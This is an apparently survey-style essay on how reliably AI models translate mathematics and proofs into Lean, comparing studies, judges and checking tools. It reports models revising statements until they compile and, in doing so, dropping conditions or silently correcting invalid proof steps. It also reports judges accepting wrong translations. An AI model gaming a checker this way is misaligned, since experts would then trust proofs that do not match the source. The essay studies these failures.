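Published rates of misformalization vary greatly, partly because the studies count different things. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four textbooks, three for undergraduates and one for a first graduate course. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) used 186 problems from ProofNet#, a corrected version of a benchmark based on undergraduate textbooks. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks, keeping the material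 as the books present it.

| Study and translator | Material | Judge | Share that compiled | Share of those judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.2, one attempt | 227 textbook statements | GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | 24% | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.2 agent with tools | The same 227 | The same, plus human review of every rejection | 87% | 34% (humans confirmed 27%) |
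| Dai and colleagues: DeepSeek V4-Pro, one attempt | 186 undergraduate problems | Claude Opus 4.7, given a reference answer in Lean | 60% | 14% |
| Dai and colleagues: DeepSeek V4-Pro, up to three retries | The same 186 | The same | 76% | 7% |
| Patel and colleagues: ReForm 8B | Graduate theorems, examples and exercises | CriticLean 32B | 19% | 52% |
| Patel and colleagues: gpt-oss-120b | Graduate definitions | CriticLean 32B | 28.5% | 41.5% |

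The judges accepted 131 of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations, which is 58% of all 227 statements but 66% of the 198 that compiled. The second figure matters more to an expert, because Lean rejects the other 29 without anyone having to read them.

Zhang and colleagues' study has the easiest figures to interpret because people checked the translations. Three reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, scored all 67 of the agent's rejected translations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The majority rated 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. A different reviewer checked 70 of the accepted translations and found three wrong. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, about six of them are wrong, so roughly 60 of the 198 statements that compiled, or three in ten, are mistranslated.

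The reviewers are also fallible. Pairs of them agreed on only 70–75% of the rejected translations used to test a later review. Checks in Lean also showed that at least three statements the majority had accepted were unfaithful. One was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

Dai and colleagues have no human labels, but they separate type errors from errors of meaning. On its first attempt, DeepSeek V4-Pro got 95 of the 186 statements right. Another 61 had the right meaning but did not compile, often because the model used a Mathlib name that doesn't exist. Fourteen had the wrong meaning and did not compile, and 16 compiled but had the wrong meaning. Lean catches every failure to compile, so only those last 16 would need a person to notice them.

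On 244 easier problems from mathematics competitions, 9.8% of the translations compiled but had the wrong meaning, about the same as the 8.6% on the harder problems. Another 21% had the right meaning but failed to compile, compared with 33% on the harder problems. At this level, more advanced mathematics seems to cause more errors that Lean catches but not many more that it misses.

In Mohammad and Sheikh's paper, two experts labelled 384 translations by an unnamed model and found 19.4% of them unfaithful.

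### Retrying until it compiles

To try to improve a translation, researchers can show the model Lean's error messages and have it revise its answer. The two studies that tested this got conflicting results on how the revisions affect the meaning.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Lean feedback raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203. The number that the judges accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Rejected statements made up nearly half of the increase in compiled statements.

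The agent's runs could end as soon as Lean reported success. The agent was also instructed to preserve the meaning, but nothing enforced this. Across the versions with Lean feedback, judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take more steps, so the extra attempts may not have caused all of these errors. Still, a model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can easily drop a condition that was keeping it from compiling.

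Dai and colleagues found that allowing up to three retries reduced the number of statements that compiled but had the wrong meaning from 16 to 10. Retrying fixed 14 of the original 16 errors but introduced eight new ones, three of them in statements that had been right the first time.

The difference between the studies may come from how often the models' first attempts compiled. Only 24% of GPT-5.2's did, so most of its final statements had been repaired, sometimes over as many as 24 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro's first attempts compiled 60% of the time, and it had only three retries. The judges also had different tasks, since Claude Opus 4.7 could compare each translation with a finished Lean statement.

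### Graduate textbooks

Patel and colleagues report much worse results. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled and passed the judge. The best model correctly translated 9.8% of theorems, examples and exercises. The best rate was 16.7% for definitions and 2.6% for about 700 entries with the longest chains of prerequisites.

CriticLean, the model that judged the translations, was trained for that task but matched human labels on only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions in a test sample, so the exact scores are uncertain. However, a translation had to compile to count as correct, and no model got more than 27.3% of the theorems, examples and exercises to compile, so scores on these would have been low even if CriticLean had accepted every translation.

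Much of the difficulty is that graduate mathematics uses concepts that Mathlib may not yet define. The average entry depends on a chain of 30 earlier ones. If a definition is missing, the model has to write it before it can state the theorem. Models did significantly better on definitions that Mathlib already contains, which they had probably also seen in training. Giving gpt-oss-120b the preceding textbook passage did not help, and its score on definitions fell from 16.7% to 15.2%.

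Errors in definitions are particularly hard to catch because a definition has no proof that could fail. They may go unnoticed until a theorem that uses the definition turns out to be suspiciously easy or impossible to prove.

These results provide little evidence about the best current systems, because Patel and colleagues tested translators no larger than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and used GPT-5.2 only as a possible judge.

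### Errors in carefully prepared statements

Human involvement does not solve the problem. miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems in English and Lean, has been a standard test for AI provers for years. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every problem by hand and found that the English and Lean versions disagreed for more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were unprovable, some because of a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Many of the others were easier than the original problems. Some left out part of the question, and others covered only non-negative numbers when the competition had asked about all real numbers.

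Such simplifications can inflate scores. Ospanov and colleagues combined a translation model, Kimina's autoformalizer, with the prover Goedel-V2-7B and ran them on the test half of the original collection. The pair proved a statement for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers gave no credit for greatly simplified versions, the score fell to 49.2%.

Automated judges can also exaggerate a translator's accuracy. With up to 128 attempts per problem, an automated judge credited the Herald translator with correctly translating 97.5% of the test problems, but human reviewers credited it with 62.7%. With a single attempt, a language-model judge was sometimes too strict, passing 58.6% of the Kimina model's translations while humans passed 88.1%. The number of attempts may explain the reversal, because even a judge that is usually strict can occasionally accept a wrong translation, and 128 attempts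 give it many chances to do so.

The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covers more problems in less depth. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Many of the warnings concern harmless uses of division or subtraction, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so this is not a count of errors. They mechanically confirmed a serious fault in 398 of the findings, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these faults, 199, are in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, and involve a file declaring something as an axiom, which a prover may be able to cite without proving anything. Most Lean benchmarks now begin as machine translations, according to the paper, so the audit does not isolate human error.

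Faulty statements can lower provers' scores as well as raise them. The researchers chose 20 problems with confirmed faults, and neither of two provers could solve any of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, by contrast, many of the faulty statements were too easy, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

Sometimes a proof exposes an error in the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a trivial proof of the formal version of Erdős Problem 124. Until then, nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask.

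Faulty reference answers can also cause correct translations to be marked wrong. In Dai and colleagues' study, two translations stayed "wrong" after retries only because the official Lean statements were faulty. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never an integer. The official version instead adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), so the sum is n/(n + 2). This is strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive n, which makes the exercise trivial, but it is 0 when n = 0, which makes the statement false. The official version comes from ProofNet#, a corrected edition that still contained this error.

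### Are newer models closing the gap?

Newer models seem to translate textbook mathematics more accurately. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 227 statements, with one attempt each and no tools. Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time and Opus's 96.0%, both higher than the rate for the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. It had accepted 20.7% of its own single attempts.

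That still leaves gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 percentage points between compiling and acceptance, but most of the rejected translations appear to be right. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed all 54 rejected translations, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They found a translation error in only four, one by Astra and three by Opus. The clearest error was in Opus's attempt to count the different group structures on a set of n elements. Lean compared the structures using the set's standard multiplication, so they all counted as the same and the total was always 1, when it should be 2 for n = 4.

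Opus was reviewing its own work here, which is not ideal, and the same procedure missed about one error in six when tested on translations with human labels. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on either reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had given different grades to two translations that Lean could prove equivalent.

A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

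e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If m and f are both 10% and the translator gets 30% of its statements wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If it gets only 1% wrong, 8% are. A study that counted rejections would therefore understate recent progress. The raw gap is also misleading because it can be small when few statements compile, as with GPT-5.2's single attempts, where it was just 4.0 points.

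Nobody has checked the translations by Astra and Opus that GPT-5.2 accepted. If about 4% of those are wrong, as in the human audit of the older agent, then roughly one in twenty of the new models' compiling statements is wrong, compared with three in ten for the agent. This rough estimate may be too favourable, because the textbooks are public and the models may have seen them in training.

None of these studies tests the newest models on graduate textbooks or on research that needs new definitions. Small error rates compound in such work. If a theorem depends on 20 new definitions, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. An expert who wants to rely on the theorem has to read every definition, unless there is a way to tell which are likely to be wrong.

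## Can a mistranslated statement be caught without an expert reading it?

Lean can expose some mistranslated statements by itself, because they are false or because their hypotheses can never hold. Others are true, sensible theorems that differ from the one in the source. Catching those requires comparing the statement with something else, such as a trusted formal version, a second translation or the original text.

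### Contradictory hypotheses

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a review tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with "false" and tries to prove the new statement. A proof would show that the hypotheses contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a similar checker, which catches contradictions such as an integer x with both x < 0 and x > 0.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a test for theorems that already have a proof. It replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. Mei and Douglas added the test while formalizing a standard reference work on special functions, after a problem with an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A model had judged the entry's translation back into English faithful,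 but a review of the proof then found that two hypotheses in the formal statement, on the completeness and the ordering of the zeros, could not both hold.

Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that there is none. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean project that took some results from the literature as assumptions. A GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours trying to refute them or to derive an implausibly strong theorem from them. It derived no such theorem, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources. According to the paper, deriving a contradiction from these claims in Lean would not have been easy. A quick automatic test would therefore probably have missed them.

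### Counterexamples and unneeded hypotheses

If the source theorem is true, a false formal statement cannot be a faithful translation. Checkers therefore try to prove the statement's negation or search for a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Mei and Douglas compute both sides of an identity at sample points. A wrong sign shows up at almost any sample point, but an identity that fails only at isolated points will probably pass. Version B of the extreme value theorem, for example, fails only for the empty set.

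Che and colleagues' tool also drops hypotheses one at a time to see whether each is needed. For example, it can confirm that (n − m) + m = n needs the hypothesis m ≤ n for natural numbers, because random testing without that hypothesis finds the counterexample n = 0, m = 1. If the original proof still works without a hypothesis, the theorem doesn't need it, and a reviewer can ask why it is there. This check would cast doubt on version C, the trivially true one, since its proof needs neither compactness nor continuity.

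When this kind of evidence was used to flag unfaithful statements among 1,527 labelled ones, about nine flags in ten were right (a precision of 0.88 to 0.96). But precision doesn't measure how many errors are missed. A translation that omits part of the conclusion, such as the equality cases of an inequality, can get through because it can still be true, have consistent hypotheses and need all of them.

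### Comparison with a trusted version

If a trusted formal statement already exists, Lean can try to prove that the new one is equivalent to it. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents a program called BEq+ that does this. It assumes one statement and tries to derive the other with a fixed list of tactics, then tries the reverse. It accepts the pair only if both attempts succeed.

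To test such programs, they also released ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 examples. Each has an English statement, a reference version in Lean, a model's translation and a human label for whether the translation means the same as the English. People labelled 1,142 of the translations as right. Of the translations BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were right, but it accepted only 48.3% of all the right ones. BEq+ is better at ranking translators than at judging single statements. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human scores.

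Using a stronger prover to raise the low acceptance rate can also lead to accepting more pairs of statements that differ in meaning. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion outright. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove equivalence for 104 pairs that differ in meaning. Under two of the four prompts, its proofs compiled in both directions for 43 and 45 of the pairs.

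Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, found the same weakness in BEq+. They chose 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements to expose the problem, and BEq+ accepted 94–96% of them as equivalent. Of the 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs labelled as different, it wrongly accepted only two with its usual tactics but 16 with a language model searching for proofs.

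Both groups respond by restricting what counts as a proof of equivalence. Li and colleagues allow only steps such as logical rearrangement and rewriting with an equation from the library, and they check whether the finished proof used the other statement. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the proofs, their method accepted up to 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 pairs that were not equivalent. Yu and colleagues compare the two statements' hypotheses and conclusions separately. Their program accepted none of the unrelated pairs but certified fewer than 60% of the correct translations.

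Li and colleagues also changed 102 of the 471 "equivalent" labels they reviewed in ProofNetVerif, and Yu and colleagues rejected 340 of 1,127. In one rejected pair, both versions state that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, but n is a natural number in one and an integer in the other. A mathematician could reasonably call these the same fact. So some of any checker's measured error is disagreement about how close a translation has to be.

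For an expert with a new theorem, the bigger difficulty is that someone has to supply the trusted version, which may itself be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 of ProofNet's 371 reference statements. The method is useful for benchmarks and training translators, but it saves little reading when the only formal statement is the one under review.

### Translating back and formalizing again

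A *round trip* checks a translation without needing a reference to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model turns an English rule into a logical formula and translates the formula back into English. Without seeing the original, it then turns the new English version into a second formula. The automated solver Z3 looks for a case where the two formulas give different results. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

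When the formulas differ, a model must check the steps in order, looking for the first one that changed the meaning, and explain the fault. Another call to the model repairs that step, and the system reruns the later steps, for up to three rounds.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from two Texas statutory codes. For each code, all the models used the same fixed vocabulary, with predicates such as whether a vehicle is on a roadway. As a separate check on meaning, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. *Drift* in the table is the share of rules for which this small model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

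| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift among passes | Drift among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. It attributed the error to the original formalization in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife ones, and redoing the whole round trip worked better than relying on these diagnoses. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%. Twenty-six of the rules still failed whichever repair method was used, and many of these had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on something else.

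Rules that failed drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, so the verdict is somewhat informative. But the drift measure is unreliable on legal text, and the only human check covered just 25 of Claude's formalizations. An author with training in formal methods judged them without seeing the verdicts, and rated 13 of the 14 passing rules faithful, but also 8 of the 11 failing ones. If the verdicts were unrelated to faithfulness, a split at least this favourable to the method would still occur about one time in five. All four faulty formalizations had only a minor detail wrong, so the sample cannot show whether a round trip catches serious mistranslations.

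Back-translating a formula and formalizing the result again may not reliably catch mistranslations. Suppose a rule bans overtaking near a bridge except on one-way roads, and the original formula drops the exception. The back-translation describes a ban with no exception, the new formula encodes that ban, and Z3 finds the two formulas equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a dropped condition can pass this way.

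A mistranslation can pass this check even if the model makes only one mistake. Only the original formalization starts from the rule, so an error there goes undetected when the later steps work perfectly. Using a different model for those steps would not help, because the missing exception would not be in its input either. Passing is direct evidence only that the formula can be translated into English and back without changing its meaning. It is evidence about the original translation mainly because rules that are hard to translate in one direction tend to be hard in the other.

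Repair can also clear a false alarm without changing the original formula, which is the one somebody would actually use. This can happen when the repair is to a later step, and Claude blamed a later step in about three-quarters of its traffic diagnoses and two-thirds of its wildlife ones.

A more direct test would be to have two models formalize the original rule separately, then compare the results. Both could still make the same mistake, such as interpreting an ambiguous "or" the same wrong way, but both would have the exception in their input. Another option is to compare the back-translation with the original text, which requires a person or a model that can judge whether the two mean the same thing.

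### Asking a model to judge

A model can judge a translation by reading the Lean beside the English. Alternatively, one model can translate the Lean back into English without seeing the source, and another can compare the two English texts. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses both methods and accepts Lean statements that are stronger than the textbook's. This is sensible if the stronger statement has been proved, because the textbook claim then follows from it.

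Mei and Douglas tested judges on three labelled sets: their own special-function statements, translations from Zhang and colleagues' textbook study, and ProofNet. Their full method combines a direct reading, a back-translation, numerical tests and the test for contradictory hypotheses, and it flags a statement if any of these finds a problem. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of wrong statements accepted, calculated from their counts, and the second is the share of right statements flagged.

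| Checker | Special functions | Textbook study | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.9% / 12.1% | 22.6% / 3.3% | 21.6% / 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% / 17.6% | 9.4% / 11.4% | 12.7% / 8.0% |
| Full method | 1.7% / 45.1% | 2.8% / 38.4% | 6.9% / 14.7% |

The special-function set includes errors that Mei and Douglas introduced on purpose, so its errors may not resemble ordinary mistranslations. Some of the statements the dataset labelled correct may also be wrong, since experts who reviewed the full method's flags found 61 defects among the textbook translations with that label.

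GPT-5.5 accepted more wrong statements on all three sets when it judged them in batches of 16. Small changes are especially easy to miss. Yu and colleagues found that LeanScorer, which has a model score each component of a statement and combines the scores, accepted 5.1% of ProofNetVerif's non-equivalent pairs but 42% of 50 statements with one small change in meaning, such as "commutative group" in place of "group". Conversely, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes flagged logically equivalent rewordings as errors.

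Accepting a wrong statement is the worse error if other people will build on the theorem. The same is true in training, since a translator rewarded for unfaithful statements learns to write more of them. Flagging correct statements matters less when someone is assembling a large dataset and can discard them, but an expert formalizing a single paper has to read each one that is flagged.

Suppose 1,000 statements compile and 5% of them are wrong, which is roughly the estimate for the newest translators on textbook material. At the rates from the textbook study, GPT-5.5 would flag about 154 statements and miss about five wrong ones. The full method would miss only one or two but flag about 413, so the expert would read around 80 more statements for each additional error caught.

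### Meaning that lies outside the statement

Judges also need to know what the surrounding text has established. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exercise about a vector space V from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. ProofNet's Lean version takes V to be a space over the complex numbers. Nothing in the exercise contradicts that, but the book says earlier that its scalars may be real or complex. The Lean theorem therefore omits the real case. The error remained in this expert-curated benchmark until other experts corrected it.

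The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, together with the relevant definitions and conventions. Four experts linked each phrase to the Lean code that expresses it and marked whether the two agree. They made 4,982 links, about a quarter of which involve the surrounding text or an unstated assumption.

Feng and colleagues then asked eight models to produce the same links. The verdicts implied by GPT-6 Astra's links had an accuracy of 93.1%, the average of its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful statements. But it identified every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Astra could therefore be good at filtering out unfaithful statements but less reliable for guiding repairs, because fixing the defect it reports may leave another in place.

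A companion set of 146 items withholds the surrounding text, which makes it impossible to tell in 85 of them whether the Lean is faithful. Astra flagged this in only 28.2% of those 85 and gave a definite verdict on the rest. Yet when Feng and colleagues supplied context that settled the meaning one way or the other, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. Astra could apply a convention it was given but seldom flagged a missing one. Someone therefore has to make sure the judge receives the right pages, and comparing the two statements line by line will not show which pages those are.

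### Expert minutes per statement

None of these studies, and apparently no others, timed experts reviewing statements with and without a filter. How much expert time each statement still needs after filtering is therefore unknown.

The available labour figures don't isolate review time. Mei and Douglas formalized around 1,000 entries in two person-months, or about 19 minutes per entry at 160 hours a month, but that covers the whole project. Annotating FaithAlign took about eight person-months, or two to three hours per item, because the experts had to link individual phrases and gather context.

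Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to check a statement. Reading all 1,000 statements in the earlier example would take 167 hours. Reading only the 154 that GPT-5.5 flags would take 26 hours, or about a minute and a half per statement averaged over all 1,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, since flagged statements are likely to be harder than average and someone has to collect the context for the judge. The expert would also miss about five wrong statements among the 846 left unread.

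## Does a machine-checked proof show that the written proof is right?

If an expert has checked the formal statement of a theorem and Lean has accepted a proof of it, then the theorem is true, barring a bug in the checker. The proof in the accompanying paper could still be wrong, because the Lean proof may use a different argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks that people call autoformalization. One is to find any proof that Lean accepts for a correctly stated theorem, with a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the text itself, including its definitions, lemmas and reasoning. The first task settles whether the theorem is true. Only the second can show that the text is right, and the text is what other mathematicians read and take lemmas from. (Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis largely avoided the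 problem because it came with only a four-page note.)

### A wrong argument with a valid Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues' simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the wrong factorization, p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and on the assertion that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiled, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorization. Someone who checked only whether the Lean proof compiled would think the original argument had passed.

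A correct argument can also change when a model translates it into Lean. Another written proof shows that the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum when A is a real symmetric matrix. It starts by changing coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean version skipped that step and wrote the sum directly as a sum of squares of A's entries. Both proofs are right, but Lean never checked the change of coordinates.

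A formal proof can differ from the written proof for the same reason that a formal statement can differ from the written statement. The model revises its draft until Lean accepts it, and nothing compares the draft with the text. If the written proof contains an invalid step, Lean will reject any faithful draft, so the model can succeed only by departing from the text.

### Four derivatives or five

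In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean. The written version is 166 pages long. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), which reported that mathematicians believed the paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

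Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. Lemma 8.6 concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and an operation N⁻¹ that undoes differentiation in one particular direction. According to the paper, controlling the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 is enough to control those of N⁻¹F up to order m:

‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ C × ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)

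The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

Both proofs break F into waves. Given bounds on m + 4 derivatives, the wave of frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Differentiating m times multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and N⁻¹ can multiply it by another |k|. That leaves |k|^−3, and in two dimensions the sum over all frequencies converges for any power that decays faster than |k|^−2. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that sums |k|^−4 instead, which requires one more derivative.

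The written calculation therefore looks right, and the Lean lemma is just weaker. The main theorem is unaffected, since Lean accepted a complete proof of it that doesn't use the stronger bound. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in other work is relying on the paper's written argument for it, which Lean did not check.

The second mismatch is larger. The paper and the Lean code prove different bounds on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof takes a less direct route that needs only an easier fact about them. The two bounds are hard to compare, and the paper's does not follow immediately from the Lean bound.

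Bastounis and colleagues say that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. OpenAI describes the repository as containing Lean formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. The mismatches do not contradict this description if "results" means only the main theorems, but a reader could easily take the word to include Lemma 8.6.

GPT-6 Astra reported the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in only three minutes and 24 seconds, but the researchers had told it which lemma to examine. They describe their own checking of both proofs as delicate and very time-consuming. An expert who wants to use Lean to confirm the paper's proof, and not just its theorem, has to match every lemma and argument with its formal counterpart. A longer paper has more of them, so checking it takes more work.

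Some people also question whether OpenAI proved the right theorem. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The dispute is about which problem was intended.

### How often translators repair mistakes

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call it *silent correction* when a translator turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked error-free, and had a language model alter each step so that it no longer held. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean statements, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each statement. A proof of the altered version was evidence of silent correction. In one case, a translator changed x from a real number to a natural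 number. This made the premise 3ˣ = 5 impossible, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

All four specialized translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the least likely of them to turn a valid step into a false statement, but it had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training these models to produce correct Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less often. The true rates could be higher for all eight models because the prover was sometimes inconclusive.

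Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested translations of whole proofs. They made 2,637 small edits to competition and textbook-style problems, such as changing 2x = 14 to 2x = 16 halfway through a calculation. Other edits reversed a symbol, or deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion. A faithful translation would preserve the error or the gap. The table gives the share of translations that did so for edits to miniF2F proofs, excluding translations in which the edit could not be traced.

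| Translator | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Of the seven systems, only ProofBridge and ProofFlow were designed to translate proofs. Even so, when an edited proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². It followed edits to the theorem itself much better, preserving about 80% of them on miniF2F.

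Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in one study and badly in the other, probably because the tasks differed. Cornish and colleagues asked only for statements, which can compile even when they are false. Gui and colleagues asked for proofs that compile, which makes it hard to keep a false step. They acknowledge that a prompt asking the model to preserve gaps and errors might give better results.

A system designed to follow the writer's reasoning can preserve most mistakes. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes one for undergraduates, who write proofs in ordinary language and see how the system interpreted each step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Mistranslation was about eleven times as common for the incorrect steps, the ones a checker is supposed to catch. In 12 cases the system corrected the student's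 error while trying to get the Lean code to compile.

Every theorem that passes is true, but the more often a system silently corrects errors, the weaker a pass is as evidence that the written proof is right. Suppose 10% of written proofs contain an error, and the system produces an accepted Lean proof for 95% of the sound ones. If it also repairs and passes 90% of the faulty ones, 9.5% of the written proofs that pass are faulty, which is close to the original 10%. If it repairs and passes only 20% of the faulty ones, the figure falls to 2.3%.

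### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They argue that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then r does not exist. Lean hides this problem because it defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Then r is 1, and the identity compiles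 with a one-word proof.

Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and say that a trustworthy translator must refuse the passage whenever r is undefined. They prove that when k is at least 9, no program can decide for every such polynomial whether r is defined, even with a subroutine that solves the halting problem. The subroutine could settle any single value of n, but there are infinitely many values to try. The problem gets harder without limit as definitions add more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

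The theorem applies only to a translator that must give a definite answer on every text, so it doesn't rule out one that sometimes returns "unsure" or refers the question to the author. A translator could also turn the hidden assumption into a separate claim, "such an n exists", and leave it for someone to prove. If the claim is false, no proof will pass and the gap stays visible. This fits Cornish and colleagues' idea of faithfulness, in which an invalid passage should become a false statement. A translator can meet that standard without determining whether the passage is valid.

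Undecidability also doesn't explain the failures seen so far. Detecting that one lemma has m + 4 and another has m + 5 is a decidable problem. Program verifiers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every text, but it doesn't establish how often a translator will misrepresent an ordinary paper.

The Meta project that Bastounis and colleagues describe is a better guide to practice. In spring 2026 Meta's researchers reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. They had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI models. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined one book for which the paper reported 56% of the target statements as formalized, and said that none was accurate. Another member, Brian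 Nugent, found that the algebraic geometry proofs covered exactly what Mathlib already contained. These forum comments address only parts of the collection, but they show that the number of compiled declarations can be a poor measure of what a project has achieved.

### The work left over from 722 manuscripts

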